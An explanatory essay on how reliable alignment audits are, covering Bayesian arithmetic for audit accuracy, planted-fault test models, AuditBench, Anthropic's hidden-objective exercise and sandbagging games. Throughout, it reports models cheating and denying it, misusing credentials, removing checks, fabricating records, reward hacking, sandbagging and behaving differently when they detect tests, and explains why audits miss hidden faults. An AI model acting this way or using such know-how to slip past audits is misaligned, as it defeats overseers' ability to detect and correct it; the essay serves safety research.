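# How AI strategy should depend on whether alignment audits are reliable

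## What is an alignment audit, and which decisions depend on it?

An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether an AI model has objectives or behaviours that its developer did not intend. Developers audit their own models, and outside bodies also conduct audits, including Apollo Research, a firm that specialises in looking for deception by AI systems. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a paper on training language models to report their own hidden goals, traces the term "alignment audit" to work that Samuel Marks and colleagues published the same year.

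People hope to base decisions on alignment audits, so a good deal of AI strategy depends on how accurate the audits are. If passing an audit were good evidence that a model is aligned, a government could make it a condition of release, and rival countries could use audits to check on each other. If audits often miss misalignment, the case is stronger for building AI more slowly, or for safeguards that work even when a model is misaligned. An audit's accuracy depends on what exactly the auditor looks for and what evidence they use.

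### Why good behaviour under test may not settle the matter

Developers shape a model's goals indirectly, through training. In much of this process, the model produces many answers, a scoring process rates them, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. When the scores do not match the developer's intentions, the model can learn habits that score well but that the developer did not want. Misalignment is a gap between what a developer intended and what the model is disposed to do.

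Mild cases are common. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute gave five leading models a set of hacking tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. OpenAI's own auditing found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that blocked them, and fabricated records without telling the user, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

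Anyone who reads the logs can see faults of this sort, but a model that behaves well wherever it expects scrutiny is harder to catch. Researchers call this scheming, which Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares it to a stock trader who breaks the law and hides the evidence. From outside, he looks as lawful as an honest colleague and better at the job. However, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said there is fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks to pursue any long-term goal.

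Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) explains the problem through *King Lear*. Lear divides his kingdom among his three daughters by asking how much they love him. The daughters know what he is measuring. Two flatter him extravagantly, and the third answers honestly and loses her share. A developer who checks that a model behaves well and then releases it is in Lear's position if the model can work out how it is being graded. Its good behaviour may come from an objective that will produce different behaviour once the test is over.

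For this to happen, a model has to tell a test from ordinary use. Recognizing that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness, and it may change how the model behaves. According to Infobae, OpenAI finds that this ability grows with each generation of models. Stronger models notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response.

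Awareness of being tested may also make a model look worse than it is, the opposite of what the Lear story suggests. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six OpenAI models heeded warnings in a test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models remarked in their reasoning that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. Their guess about the test's purpose mattered most. Models that correctly guessed it was about heeding warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Six models are a small sample, and Hsu and Arnesen describe their matching of tests to real cases as approximate. Still, the study gives a reason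 to distrust low test scores as well as high ones.

### Three activities that share a name

People in the field use "audit" and "evaluation" loosely, for at least three activities. NPR distinguishes tests of a model's capabilities, searches for problematic behaviour, and assessments of a company's safety protocols.

A capability test measures what a model can do when it tries. In late 2026 the AI Security Institute tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a simulated company network. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, as Enikos.gr's *Δύο μοντέλα της OpenAI «έσπασαν» σε λίγες ώρες το δυσκολότερο τεστ κυβερνοασφάλειας* reported. A success like this is strong evidence that a model has the skill, at least for that network and under those conditions, which included no human defenders. A failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks the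 skill, because it might be holding back.

Investigations of behaviour examine what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures one such tendency, reward hacking, in which a model pursues a high score without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, over 25 scenarios, to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI's own report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, records more signs of evaluation awareness than in the previous model. The low rate could therefore mean that GPT-6.2 Astra seldom cheats, or only that it seldom cheats when it spots a test, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

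An alignment audit is one of these investigations of behaviour, but a fixed set of scenarios is only its first step. The auditor then follows up odd answers, guesses what caused them, and looks for evidence that would confirm the guess or rule it out.

An audit of a company examines its people and rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "audit" in this sense, to mean outside assessment of the safety and security practices of leading AI companies, and Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) lists separate audits of training plans, deployment, security and governance. Two typical questions, from Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), are whether the company's monitoring covers every place where it runs a model, and how the company responds when something worrying turns up. The answers don't settle whether a model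 is aligned, since even a well-run company may have a misaligned one.

Six AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026. As NPR describes it, they promised to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions, and also to work with an independent auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. If that description is accurate, a company could keep its promise about the auditor without any outsider investigating a model's goals.

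### What an auditor can look at

Lear had only his daughters' speeches to go on. An alignment auditor can draw on more than that, provided the company allows it.

The most accessible evidence comes from conversations and simulated tasks. An auditor can talk to the model, or give it a made-up job with imitation files and tools and see what it does. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to get around a rehearsed answer. In prefilling, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. Training a model to keep a secret will mostly teach it to do so as the assistant, so it sometimes reveals the secret when writing as the user.

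Training data can show where a model's bad behavior came from. If the scoring process rewarded flattery or disabling safety checks, an auditor who reads the data has a lead before questioning the model. This access can determine whether an audit succeeds. In an exercise that Anthropic ran in 2025, the only team without the training data was also the only team that failed to find the fault.

Companies also use new models for their own work, often long before release, and records of this use show how the models behave outside staged tests. Infobae reports one case from OpenAI. A user told an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat program. The agent took this to include security notifications and switched them off. A test designer would be unlikely to think of that scenario in advance. However, such records contain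 only the situations that happened to come up.

An auditor can also search a model's chain of thought, the text in which current models work through a task before they act, for signs of intent. This works as long as the text reflects what drives the behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that states its intention to cheat, which a monitor can catch more easily than a model that leaves the intention out. Apollo Research wants developers to be able to make four claims about a model, one of which is that monitors would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred. The other three concern what training rewarded, what tests and attempts at provocation bring out, and what happened in internal use.

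An auditor can also look inside the model at its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Sparse autoencoders break these numbers down into features, patterns that often correspond to something a person can name, such as cooking or flattery. If a suspicious feature is active during an innocent-looking task, that is a clue. The auditor can then strengthen or weaken the feature to see whether the model's behaviour changes, which gives evidence about causes that conversation with the model cannot provide.

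Researchers classify these methods by the access they require. Black-box access lets an auditor send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect or alter the model's internals. Neither term covers training data or the company's internal records, which an outside auditor can see only if the company shares them.

Audits also differ in what they reveal. *Spilling the Beans* points out that linear probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's activations, can show only whether the model has a misaligned objective, and that identifying the objective takes other methods. A reliable yes or no might be enough for a regulator deciding whether to allow a release, but a developer who has to repair the model needs to know what is wrong with it.

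None of this shows how well the tools work, because nobody knows in advance what faults an ordinary model has. Researchers therefore build planted-fault models (they call them "model organisms"), which they deliberately train to have a hidden fault, and test whether auditors can find it. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 of them, each with one of 14 behaviours such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to some country. They planted the faults in two ways, then trained the models not to admit to them.

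Researchers can measure an audit's accuracy when they already know whether the model is misaligned. Detection power is the probability that an audit flags a misaligned model, and the miss rate is one minus that probability. The false-alarm rate is the probability that an audit flags a sound model, so to estimate it researchers must also have auditors test sound models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that audit success depended heavily on how they had trained the fault into the model, so detection power measured on planted faults may not hold for faults that arise by accident.

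### The strategies at stake

Some strategies use audit results directly. Verify-then-deploy allows a developer to use a model only after it has passed an audit. The developer might present the result as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated finding occurs, such as stopping training if an audit uncovers sabotage. Under international verification, countries would use audits to check one another's compliance with an agreement about the models they build.

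The less people trust audits, the more attractive other strategies become. One is to slow down. The moderate version, called pacing, slows capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. This position is no longer held only by outsiders. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that the industry cannot responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Another strategy is to use control-style safeguards, such as monitoring, containment and restricted permissions, which aim to prevent harm even if the model is misaligned. OpenAI now favours training its frontier models without live internet access, and says it relies heavily on containment at this stage because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. A third strategy is to limit what developers train a model to do, or how capable a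 model they may build, so that a misaligned model could do less damage.

Some of these strategies need an audit to certify that a particular model is safe, while others only need it to find some faults some of the time. Suppose an audit catches three in ten misaligned models. Each one it catches gives the developer something to fix and lawmakers a concrete case to examine. Apollo Research argued in 2023 that an audit need not catch everything to be worthwhile, since finding some flaws already reduces risk. But a misaligned model has a 70% chance of passing the audit in this example, so a pass is a poor reason to release a model. In the same document, Apollo concedes that behavioural tests can at best prove that a model has dangerous capabilities, never that it lacks them.

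OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing, in which AI agents use a great deal of computing power to search for failures, alongside fixed tests and monitoring. Adversarial auditing finds faults that the other methods miss. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, it does not show how often those faults occur in real use. Developers need some idea of that frequency to decide whether to release a model.

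Using an audit to find faults can even make it unreliable as a certificate. If a developer retrains a model until it passes, the audit has helped shape the model, and Apollo Research warns that the models that pass every test may be the ones best at deception. An if-then commitment to act on bad results can work with a mediocre audit, so long as false alarms are rare. But it needs an audit that can certify the model once people treat the absence of bad results as permission to go ahead.

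These questions became practical in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and the White House accord followed in September. In November, OpenAI agreed to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who find the evaluators' access too narrow. By November, OpenAI had also held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

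## How accurate must an audit be before a pass means anything?

A pass lowers the probability that a model is misaligned, provided the audit flags misaligned models at a higher rate (the detection power, d) than sound ones (the false-alarm rate, f). The size of the drop depends on d, f and the prior, p, which is the probability, before the audit, that the model is misaligned.

Suppose a developer audits 1,000 models and 100 of them are misaligned (p = 10%). The audit catches half of the misaligned models (d = 50%) and wrongly flags one sound model in twenty (f = 5%). Then 50 misaligned models pass, along with 855 of the 900 sound ones. Of the 905 models that pass, 5.5% are misaligned, so a model that passes is a little over half as likely to be misaligned as one that hasn't been audited.

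Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

P(misaligned, given a pass) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the share of all models that are misaligned and pass anyway. The denominator adds the share that are sound and pass. With the same p and f, raising detection power from 90% to 99% cuts the risk after a pass by a factor of ten, from 1.2% to 0.12%, because that risk is roughly proportional to the miss rate, which falls from 10% to 1%.

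False alarms affect the meaning of a pass less than missed detections do. If the audit with 90% detection power wrongly flagged half of all sound models, the risk after a pass would be 2.2% instead of 1.2%. But if an audit flags sound models at the same rate as misaligned ones, a pass carries no information, and if it flags sound models at a higher rate, a pass makes misalignment more likely.

This can happen in practice. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute with outside partners. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests, meaning they concealed how capable they were. The other three were sound, but the team had given them odd habits, such as piling up double negatives, to mislead the auditors. In the first phase, the auditors flagged all three sound models and one sandbagger.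 They cleared only the other sandbagger. Five models are far too few to estimate an error rate.

### How much risk is tolerable

Whether a risk of 1.2% is low enough depends on what people gain from using the model and what they lose if it is misaligned. Let B be the benefit of using a sound model and L the loss from using a misaligned one, both compared with not using the model. If r is the probability of misalignment, using the model pays off on average when (1 − r)B is greater than rL. The highest tolerable risk is therefore:

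r = B / (B + L)

A loss 99 times the size of the benefit gives a tolerance of 1%, and a loss 999 times the size gives 0.1%. Rearranging Bayes' theorem then gives the detection power that a tolerance requires:

d = 1 − [r / (1 − r)] × (1 − p)(1 − f) / p

With p at 10% and f at 5%, a 1% tolerance requires a detection power of about 91%, and a 0.1% tolerance requires about 99.1%. The same calculation also works in the other direction, to find how large the possible loss can be before a pass stops justifying use:

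| Detection power | Risk after a pass | Largest loss that still justifies use, as a multiple of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 5.5% | 17 |
| 90% | 1.2% | 86 |
| 99% | 0.12% | 855 |

People can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about the tolerance. A developer collects much of the benefit of a release, while outsiders may bear much of the loss, so a developer that counts only its own gains and losses will accept more risk than the public would. The benefit also depends on what people could use instead. If an older model that they already trust can do most of the job, the new one adds little and the tolerance should be low. The loss depends on where the model works and what it has permission to do. For a loss as large as a permanent global catastrophe, the formula gives a tolerance so close to zero that no realistic audit could meet it on its own.

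### Why people disagree about the starting risk

The detection power an audit needs depends as much on the prior as on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the audit needs a detection power of about 91% if the prior is 1%, and 99.9% if the prior is 50%.

Part of the disagreement is about which faults count. If any unintended habit makes a model misaligned, p is close to 100% for current models, since all five models the AI Security Institute tested for cheating did cheat. If only scheming counts, p may be very low. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) says it is quite possible that current models never deceive strategically in natural settings. Estimates for future models are more speculative. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) treats misaligned superintelligence as a serious danger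 but acknowledges that experts disagree about how large the risk is.

Audit results alone can't settle the question, because the share of models flagged depends on both p and d. Suppose auditors who never raise false alarms flag 5% of the models they examine. It could be that 5% of the models are misaligned and the auditors catch them all, or that half are misaligned and the auditors catch one in ten.

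*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) makes a similar point about counting a model's failures. Researchers who know an audit's chance of detecting a failure can estimate the true number of failures by dividing the number found by that chance. Otherwise, the audit gives only an upper limit on how aligned the model is. In the paper's toy model, true alignment falls from 90.0% to 47.8% as the AI model grows, but audit results could stay roughly flat if audits became less sensitive over the same range. The fall follows from an assumption that undetectable failures grow fastest, so it illustrates a possibility rather than a forecast.

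### How hard it is to prove high detection power

If auditors' true miss rate is m, their chance of catching all n independent models with planted faults is (1 − m)^n. When they do catch them all, researchers can rule out a miss rate of m or higher with 95% confidence if n is large enough to make that chance less than 5%. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% or higher takes 299 models if the auditors miss none, and 473 if they miss one.

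By the same calculation, an audit needs about 34 catches in a row to prove that it meets the tolerance formula's 91% threshold for detection power, and about 349 to prove that it meets the 99.1% threshold.

Existing collections of planted-fault models are smaller than that. Catching all 56 of the models that Sheshadri and colleagues built would show only that the auditors' miss rate is below about 5.2%. That figure is too optimistic, because the collection contains 14 behaviours in four versions each. An auditor who thinks to look for flattery may find it in all four versions, while one who doesn't may miss all four. If auditors always caught either every version of a behaviour or none, the effective sample would be 14, and a perfect score would show only that the miss rate is below about 19%.

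The right figure probably lies between 5.2% and 19%. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but found excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. Success therefore depends a good deal on which fault the researchers planted, and also on how they planted it.

Repeating the audits does not solve this problem. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The repeated runs give a good estimate of how often the investigator succeeds on those models, but they add no new faults to the sample.

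The problem is worse for human audits. Taylor and colleagues used ten models across a practice round and the final game, and four of them sandbagged. Even catching all four would have been compatible with a miss rate of about 50%. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate detection rates from ten models and one team of auditors. The auditors had 240 person-hours for the five models in the final game. At that pace, one person working full-time would need about seven years to audit 299 models with planted faults, and more time to audit sound models to measure false alarms.

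### When several checks miss the same thing

A developer might hope to catch 99% of misaligned models by combining weaker checks. If two checks each miss 10% of these models, and their misses are independent, only 1% of misaligned models (10% × 10%) will get past both.

Reliability engineers are wary of this multiplication, because two backup pumps may share a power supply or a maintenance error. A common-cause miss is the equivalent in auditing, a failure that defeats several checks at once. The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, which splits each check's miss rate, q, into two parts. A fraction β of the misses is shared by all the checks, and the rest are independent. For two checks:

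Chance that both miss = βq + [(1 − β)q]²

If each check misses 10% of the time and half of those misses are shared, both miss 5% + (5% × 5%) = 5.25% of the time, about five times the rate for independent checks. With p at 10% and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, a model that passed both would carry a risk of about 0.6%, compared with 0.12% if the checks were independent.

Adding more checks of the same kind barely helps. A third lowers the combined miss rate from 5.25% to 5.01%, and further ones can't bring it below 5%. To reach 99.1% detection power together, three such checks could share no more than about 8% of their misses. Each added check also adds false alarms. If a model has to pass three independent checks that each wrongly flag 5% of sound models, about 14% of sound models will fail.

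Evaluation awareness is an obvious reason why different audits might miss the same problem. A model that recognises tests could use that ability to get through a fixed set of scenarios, a long interview and a simulated job. Sheshadri and colleagues also provide some evidence of shared misses. On their hardest models, none of the 12 extra tools raised the investigator's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. The shared weakness may lie in the investigator, since the same AI model used every tool, but that would be just as bad for a developer relying on the combined result.

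The same problem affects larger bodies of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute examine a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to align their successors. At each stage, someone has to combine the evidence into one estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming. They imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that it isn't. If the papers are treated as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But they may all rest on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, in which case the true probability is much higher.

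Passing many tests is much weaker evidence if the tests all rely on a theory that might be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of scheming, and that ten papers each report a test that a scheming model passes half the time and a model that isn't scheming always passes. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.01%. But if there is a 20% chance that the theory behind all ten tests is wrong, and a scheming model would then pass every one, ten passes reduce it only to about 2.2%. Another hundred passes on tests based on the same theory would barely lower it further.

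Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors to be worse when AI agents do the research, since copies of one model have the same training and so tend to make the same mistakes. Human reviewers also share biases. Mapping the overlaps would help, and engineers who write safety cases already have methods for this. But the overlaps can change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would become wrong at the same time. An estimate of β from earlier models could then be badly wrong.

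In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful about empirical alignment research. He argues that it looks much like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that this record comes from repeated correction, and that a developer may release a misaligned model before anyone notices the mistake. Carlsmith's optimism therefore seems safest for claims that researchers can test before release, such as how often an audit catches planted faults. It is much harder to test how often an audit would catch faults that nobody planted.

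### Do results on planted faults carry over to natural ones?

The calculations so far treat the miss rate as a fixed property of the audit, as it might be for an X-ray inspection of welds. A crack does not react to inspection, so an inspector's record on past welds is a fair guide to the next one. But when a model hides its fault, its chance of passing depends on how well it recognises the test and behaves as if it had no fault. Catching 299 models with planted faults therefore puts an upper bound on the miss rate only for models that hide no better than those 299 did.

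An excellent record of catching planted faults can be misleading if even a few naturally misaligned models hide well. Suppose auditors miss 1% of planted-fault models, and nine in ten naturally misaligned models are just as easy to catch. If the remaining one in ten hide well enough to pass half the time, auditors miss (0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 50%) = 5.9% of naturally misaligned models. Testing more planted-fault models of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

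Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have the test cases they would need. They distinguish reflexive deception, such as an opossum playing dead by instinct, from strategic deception, such as a poker player bluffing to influence what an opponent believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the opossum.

It can be hard to tell which kind of deception a model is engaged in. In one of their examples, a model learned to summarise loan applications, with rewards that favoured applicants of certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model came to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. Its summaries alone don't show whether it was trying to get around the monitor or had picked up a reflex to write about some nationalities more harshly.

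An audit that catches reflexes might also catch strategic deception, but Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can check, because researchers have no examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. Planting a fault in a model doesn't solve this problem, because training the model to hide a false belief more stubbornly also makes it harder to confirm that the model holds the belief.

Whether auditors can detect even a simple fault depends heavily on how researchers planted it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven methods to train each quirk into the models, adjusting the training so that all versions showed the quirk about equally often. They then tried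 to uncover the quirks with four tools that read or alter activations.

The tools' success varied widely between versions of the same quirk. Quirks were often harder to find when researchers used the most realistic method, which worked the quirk into a stage of the model's original training instead of adding a separate round of training afterwards. They were generally much harder to find in models that had acquired them by imitating another model's answers. If natural faults resemble these cases, scores on ordinary planted-fault models overstate how well the tools would find them.

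Tests on models with planted faults may also understate how well audits work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a fault often damages the model in other ways. One model, for instance, began to repeat itself in ordinary conversation. They tested 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words. It revealed the planted fault more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). When they retrained 80 models from another collection by a different method, the logit lens's results improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most. A fault might therefore be easier to find in a healthy model than in the damaged ones that researchers often use for tests.

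These findings are compatible, since one concerns how the fault enters the model and the other what else the training breaks. Together they leave it unclear whether planted-fault tests make audits look better or worse than they are. Taylor and colleagues are similarly unsure whether their sandbagging models were harder or easier to catch than natural ones. Their models learned to underperform through direct training, so they didn't need to reason about it in text that auditors could read, which may have made them harder to catch than models that sandbag by accident. But a model that sandbags to serve a goal of its own might adapt when auditors try to draw out its abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones, because the narrow training used to plant a fault changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model.

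Planted-fault scores have no standard correction because we don't know whether they are too high or too low. Researchers can plant faults in many ways and report results for each, as Sheshadri and colleagues recommend. A regulator could then rely on the worst result instead of the average. That would be more cautious, but it wouldn't show how well the audit works on models that hide their faults better than any of the test models.

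### What a moderately accurate audit is worth

An audit that is far less than 99% accurate can still be worth running, because a flag can be strong evidence of misalignment even when a pass is only weak reassurance. If an audit flags a fraction d of misaligned models and a fraction f of aligned ones, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is misaligned by (1 − d)/(1 − f), and a flag multiplies them by d/f. With d at 50% and f at 5%, a pass roughly halves the odds and a flag multiplies them by ten. If the prior probability of misalignment is 10%, a flag raises it to about 53%.

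Even this weak reassurance has some value. With no audit and a 10% prior, using a model makes sense only if the possible loss is less than 9 times the benefit. A pass from this audit raises the limit to 17 times. That could justify approving a model for routine office work, but not for work where a failure could be catastrophic.

Smith and colleagues agree that partial detection is useful, writing that a deception detector with "any signal at all" could help during safety tests, in everyday use and in training. A moderate chance of detection may also deter cheating between rivals, and it is more useful when a harmful plan takes many steps, with several chances to catch it.

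All of these uses require the audit to catch natural faults more often than it flags sound models, and planted-fault tests can't guarantee that. Smith and colleagues say people need evidence that a detector works before they take costly steps because of it, such as pausing a deployment. They need this evidence most when the detector flags a model whose behaviour looks normal, and less when the auditor can point to something specific that others can investigate, such as a suspicious answer or a flaw in the training data.

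## How accurate are alignment audits now?

Nobody has measured how often auditors catch faults that arise by accident. The closest substitutes are tests on models with deliberately planted faults, where success rates range from 13% to 87% depending on the auditor, the tools and how the researchers planted the fault. Most of these tests included no fault-free models, so they don't measure how often auditors raise false alarms. For the models that companies use and sell, the evidence consists of the companies' own risk ratings, a few outside reviews, and several incidents in 2026 that revealed what earlier assessments had found or missed.

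### The hidden-objective exercise

In early 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to seek high scores from its reward model, and then asked other researchers to work out what was wrong with it. A reward model is a second AI model that imitates human judgements and supplies the scores used in training. The Anthropic researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Haiku on made-up documents that presented these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

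The researchers left the other five biases out of this training to test what the model had learned, and it exploited those too. The only link between these five and the first 47 was the documents' claim that reward models rate them all highly, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly. At first the model readily explained this objective to anyone who asked, so they trained it not to reveal it.

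Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been made. Only three of them could also search a representative sample of its training data. After the teams had done an open-ended investigation, the organisers showed each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked why the model did it and what else it did for the same reason. To answer correctly, a team had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and list all 52 behaviours.

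The three teams with training data succeeded, and the fourth failed. Each successful team made its breakthrough by finding the small set of documents about reward-model errors. After that, a team could read the list of errors or ask the model for it. On the fastest team, one researcher used a sparse autoencoder to find the documents in 90 minutes. The researcher prompted the model with a sentence about an AI that might behave in concerning ways, then looked through the features that became active.

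When Anthropic's researchers put the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, it found the incriminating documents just as well as the autoencoder did. The autoencoder's success here is therefore weak evidence that it can extract a model's secrets from its activations. It did better than search on a harder problem, in which the auditor starts with a strange omelette recipe that includes chocolate. Searching the training data for the recipe turns up more recipes, but some of the features active while the model writes it are about reward-model errors. By switching these features on and off, the researchers showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

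Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from one model and four teams, and points out that a real fault may not come with a small set of documents that explain it. A goal that a model picked up through trial and error would leave no such documents. The teams also knew they were looking for a fault, so they never had to decide whether there was one, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

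### AI agents as auditors

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Skilled auditors are also scarce. Anthropic then gave the work to AI agents, which can start afresh as often as researchers like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), it tested three agents, each on a different job.

One agent, an investigator, examined the same model as the four human teams. It could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools (tools for reading a model's internal workings). It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick with an early idea, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Both rates may overstate its ability, since the researchers had also used this model while developing the agent.

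Another agent built tests for behaviours that a researcher named, such as flattery. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished a model with the planted behaviour from one without it. The failures mostly involved subtle or rare behaviours. This is the highest of the three scores and the only one that involved models without the planted behaviour. However, the task is easier than an audit because the agent is told what to look for.

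The last agent held hundreds of conversations with a model at once and flagged any that seemed concerning. Anthropic reports that it found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but this figure doesn't include the false leads it flagged. The result also depends on a careful human reader, because a person had to read through the many flagged conversations.

Anthropic also used these agents on Claude Opus 4 before releasing it. They found traits that nobody had planted, including what the company calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, in which conversations drift towards ecstatic spiritual talk. Automated audits can therefore find some unplanted traits, but nobody knows how many they miss, because there is no complete list of a production model's traits to check against.

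### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built their 56 planted-fault models from Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available model from Meta, to test auditing tools on more than one case. Half of the models learned their fault from 40,000 invented documents describing it, and the other half from 3,000 conversations that showed the fault and 3,000 ordinary ones. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The weaker method trained them to imitate answers that did not reveal the fault, and the stronger one also penalised answers that did.

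The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. After an investigation of fixed length, it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. If any of the ten was right, the attempt counted as a success. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one additional tool. Sheshadri and colleagues report these success rates across all 56 models:

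| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tool, text completion, drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text, which sometimes brings out material it absorbed in training. The helper writes up to 100 openings at a time and collects the continuations. This tool reached 86.6% on models that had learned their fault from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It will probably do worse elsewhere, because a model trained on documents about its own fault is likely to produce similar text when asked to continue a document.

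The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% on this easiest group. It was 22.2% on the hardest group, whose models learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. A developer auditing a new model cannot know which group a fault that arose naturally would resemble.

The white-box tools did worse than the three best black-box ones. On the easiest group, they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. Making a model more "honest" hurt the agent's results most, because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

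Activations can still hold useful clues. One of the 14 behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified it in 1 of 16 runs on a model from the easiest group. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance, it succeeded in 8. But it succeeded in 15 using text completion with a helper, which required no access to the model's internals. If that pattern held for natural faults, outside auditors could do a lot without white-box access, but text completion works so well partly because of how these faults were made.

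These percentages do not quite measure detection power. The task was harder than detection because the agent had to name the fault, but it was much easier in other ways, since all 56 models had a planted fault, the agent was told to find one, and wrong guesses were not penalized. AuditBench therefore gives no false-alarm rate. An agent that made ten accusations against every model would meet the benchmark's requirements, but a regulator could not use it to decide which models to release.

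Sheshadri and colleagues found one fault that they had not planted. Some of their models would finish an answer and then write a made-up reply from the user. An AI model found this fault by scanning 11,060 transcripts of the audits, about a fifth of which were affected. The fault arose because some training examples mistakenly contained a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. This is a rare case of an audit-like search catching a natural fault whose cause researchers could then confirm. However, the fault was easy to catch because it was common, visible in the text, and not something the models had learned to hide.

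### Hits and false alarms on sandbagging models

Taylor and colleagues' exercise at the AI Security Institute is the main test in which auditors had to tell faulty models from sound ones without a hint. In the first phase, the auditors missed one of the two sandbagging models, which deliberately underperformed, and wrongly flagged all three sound models.

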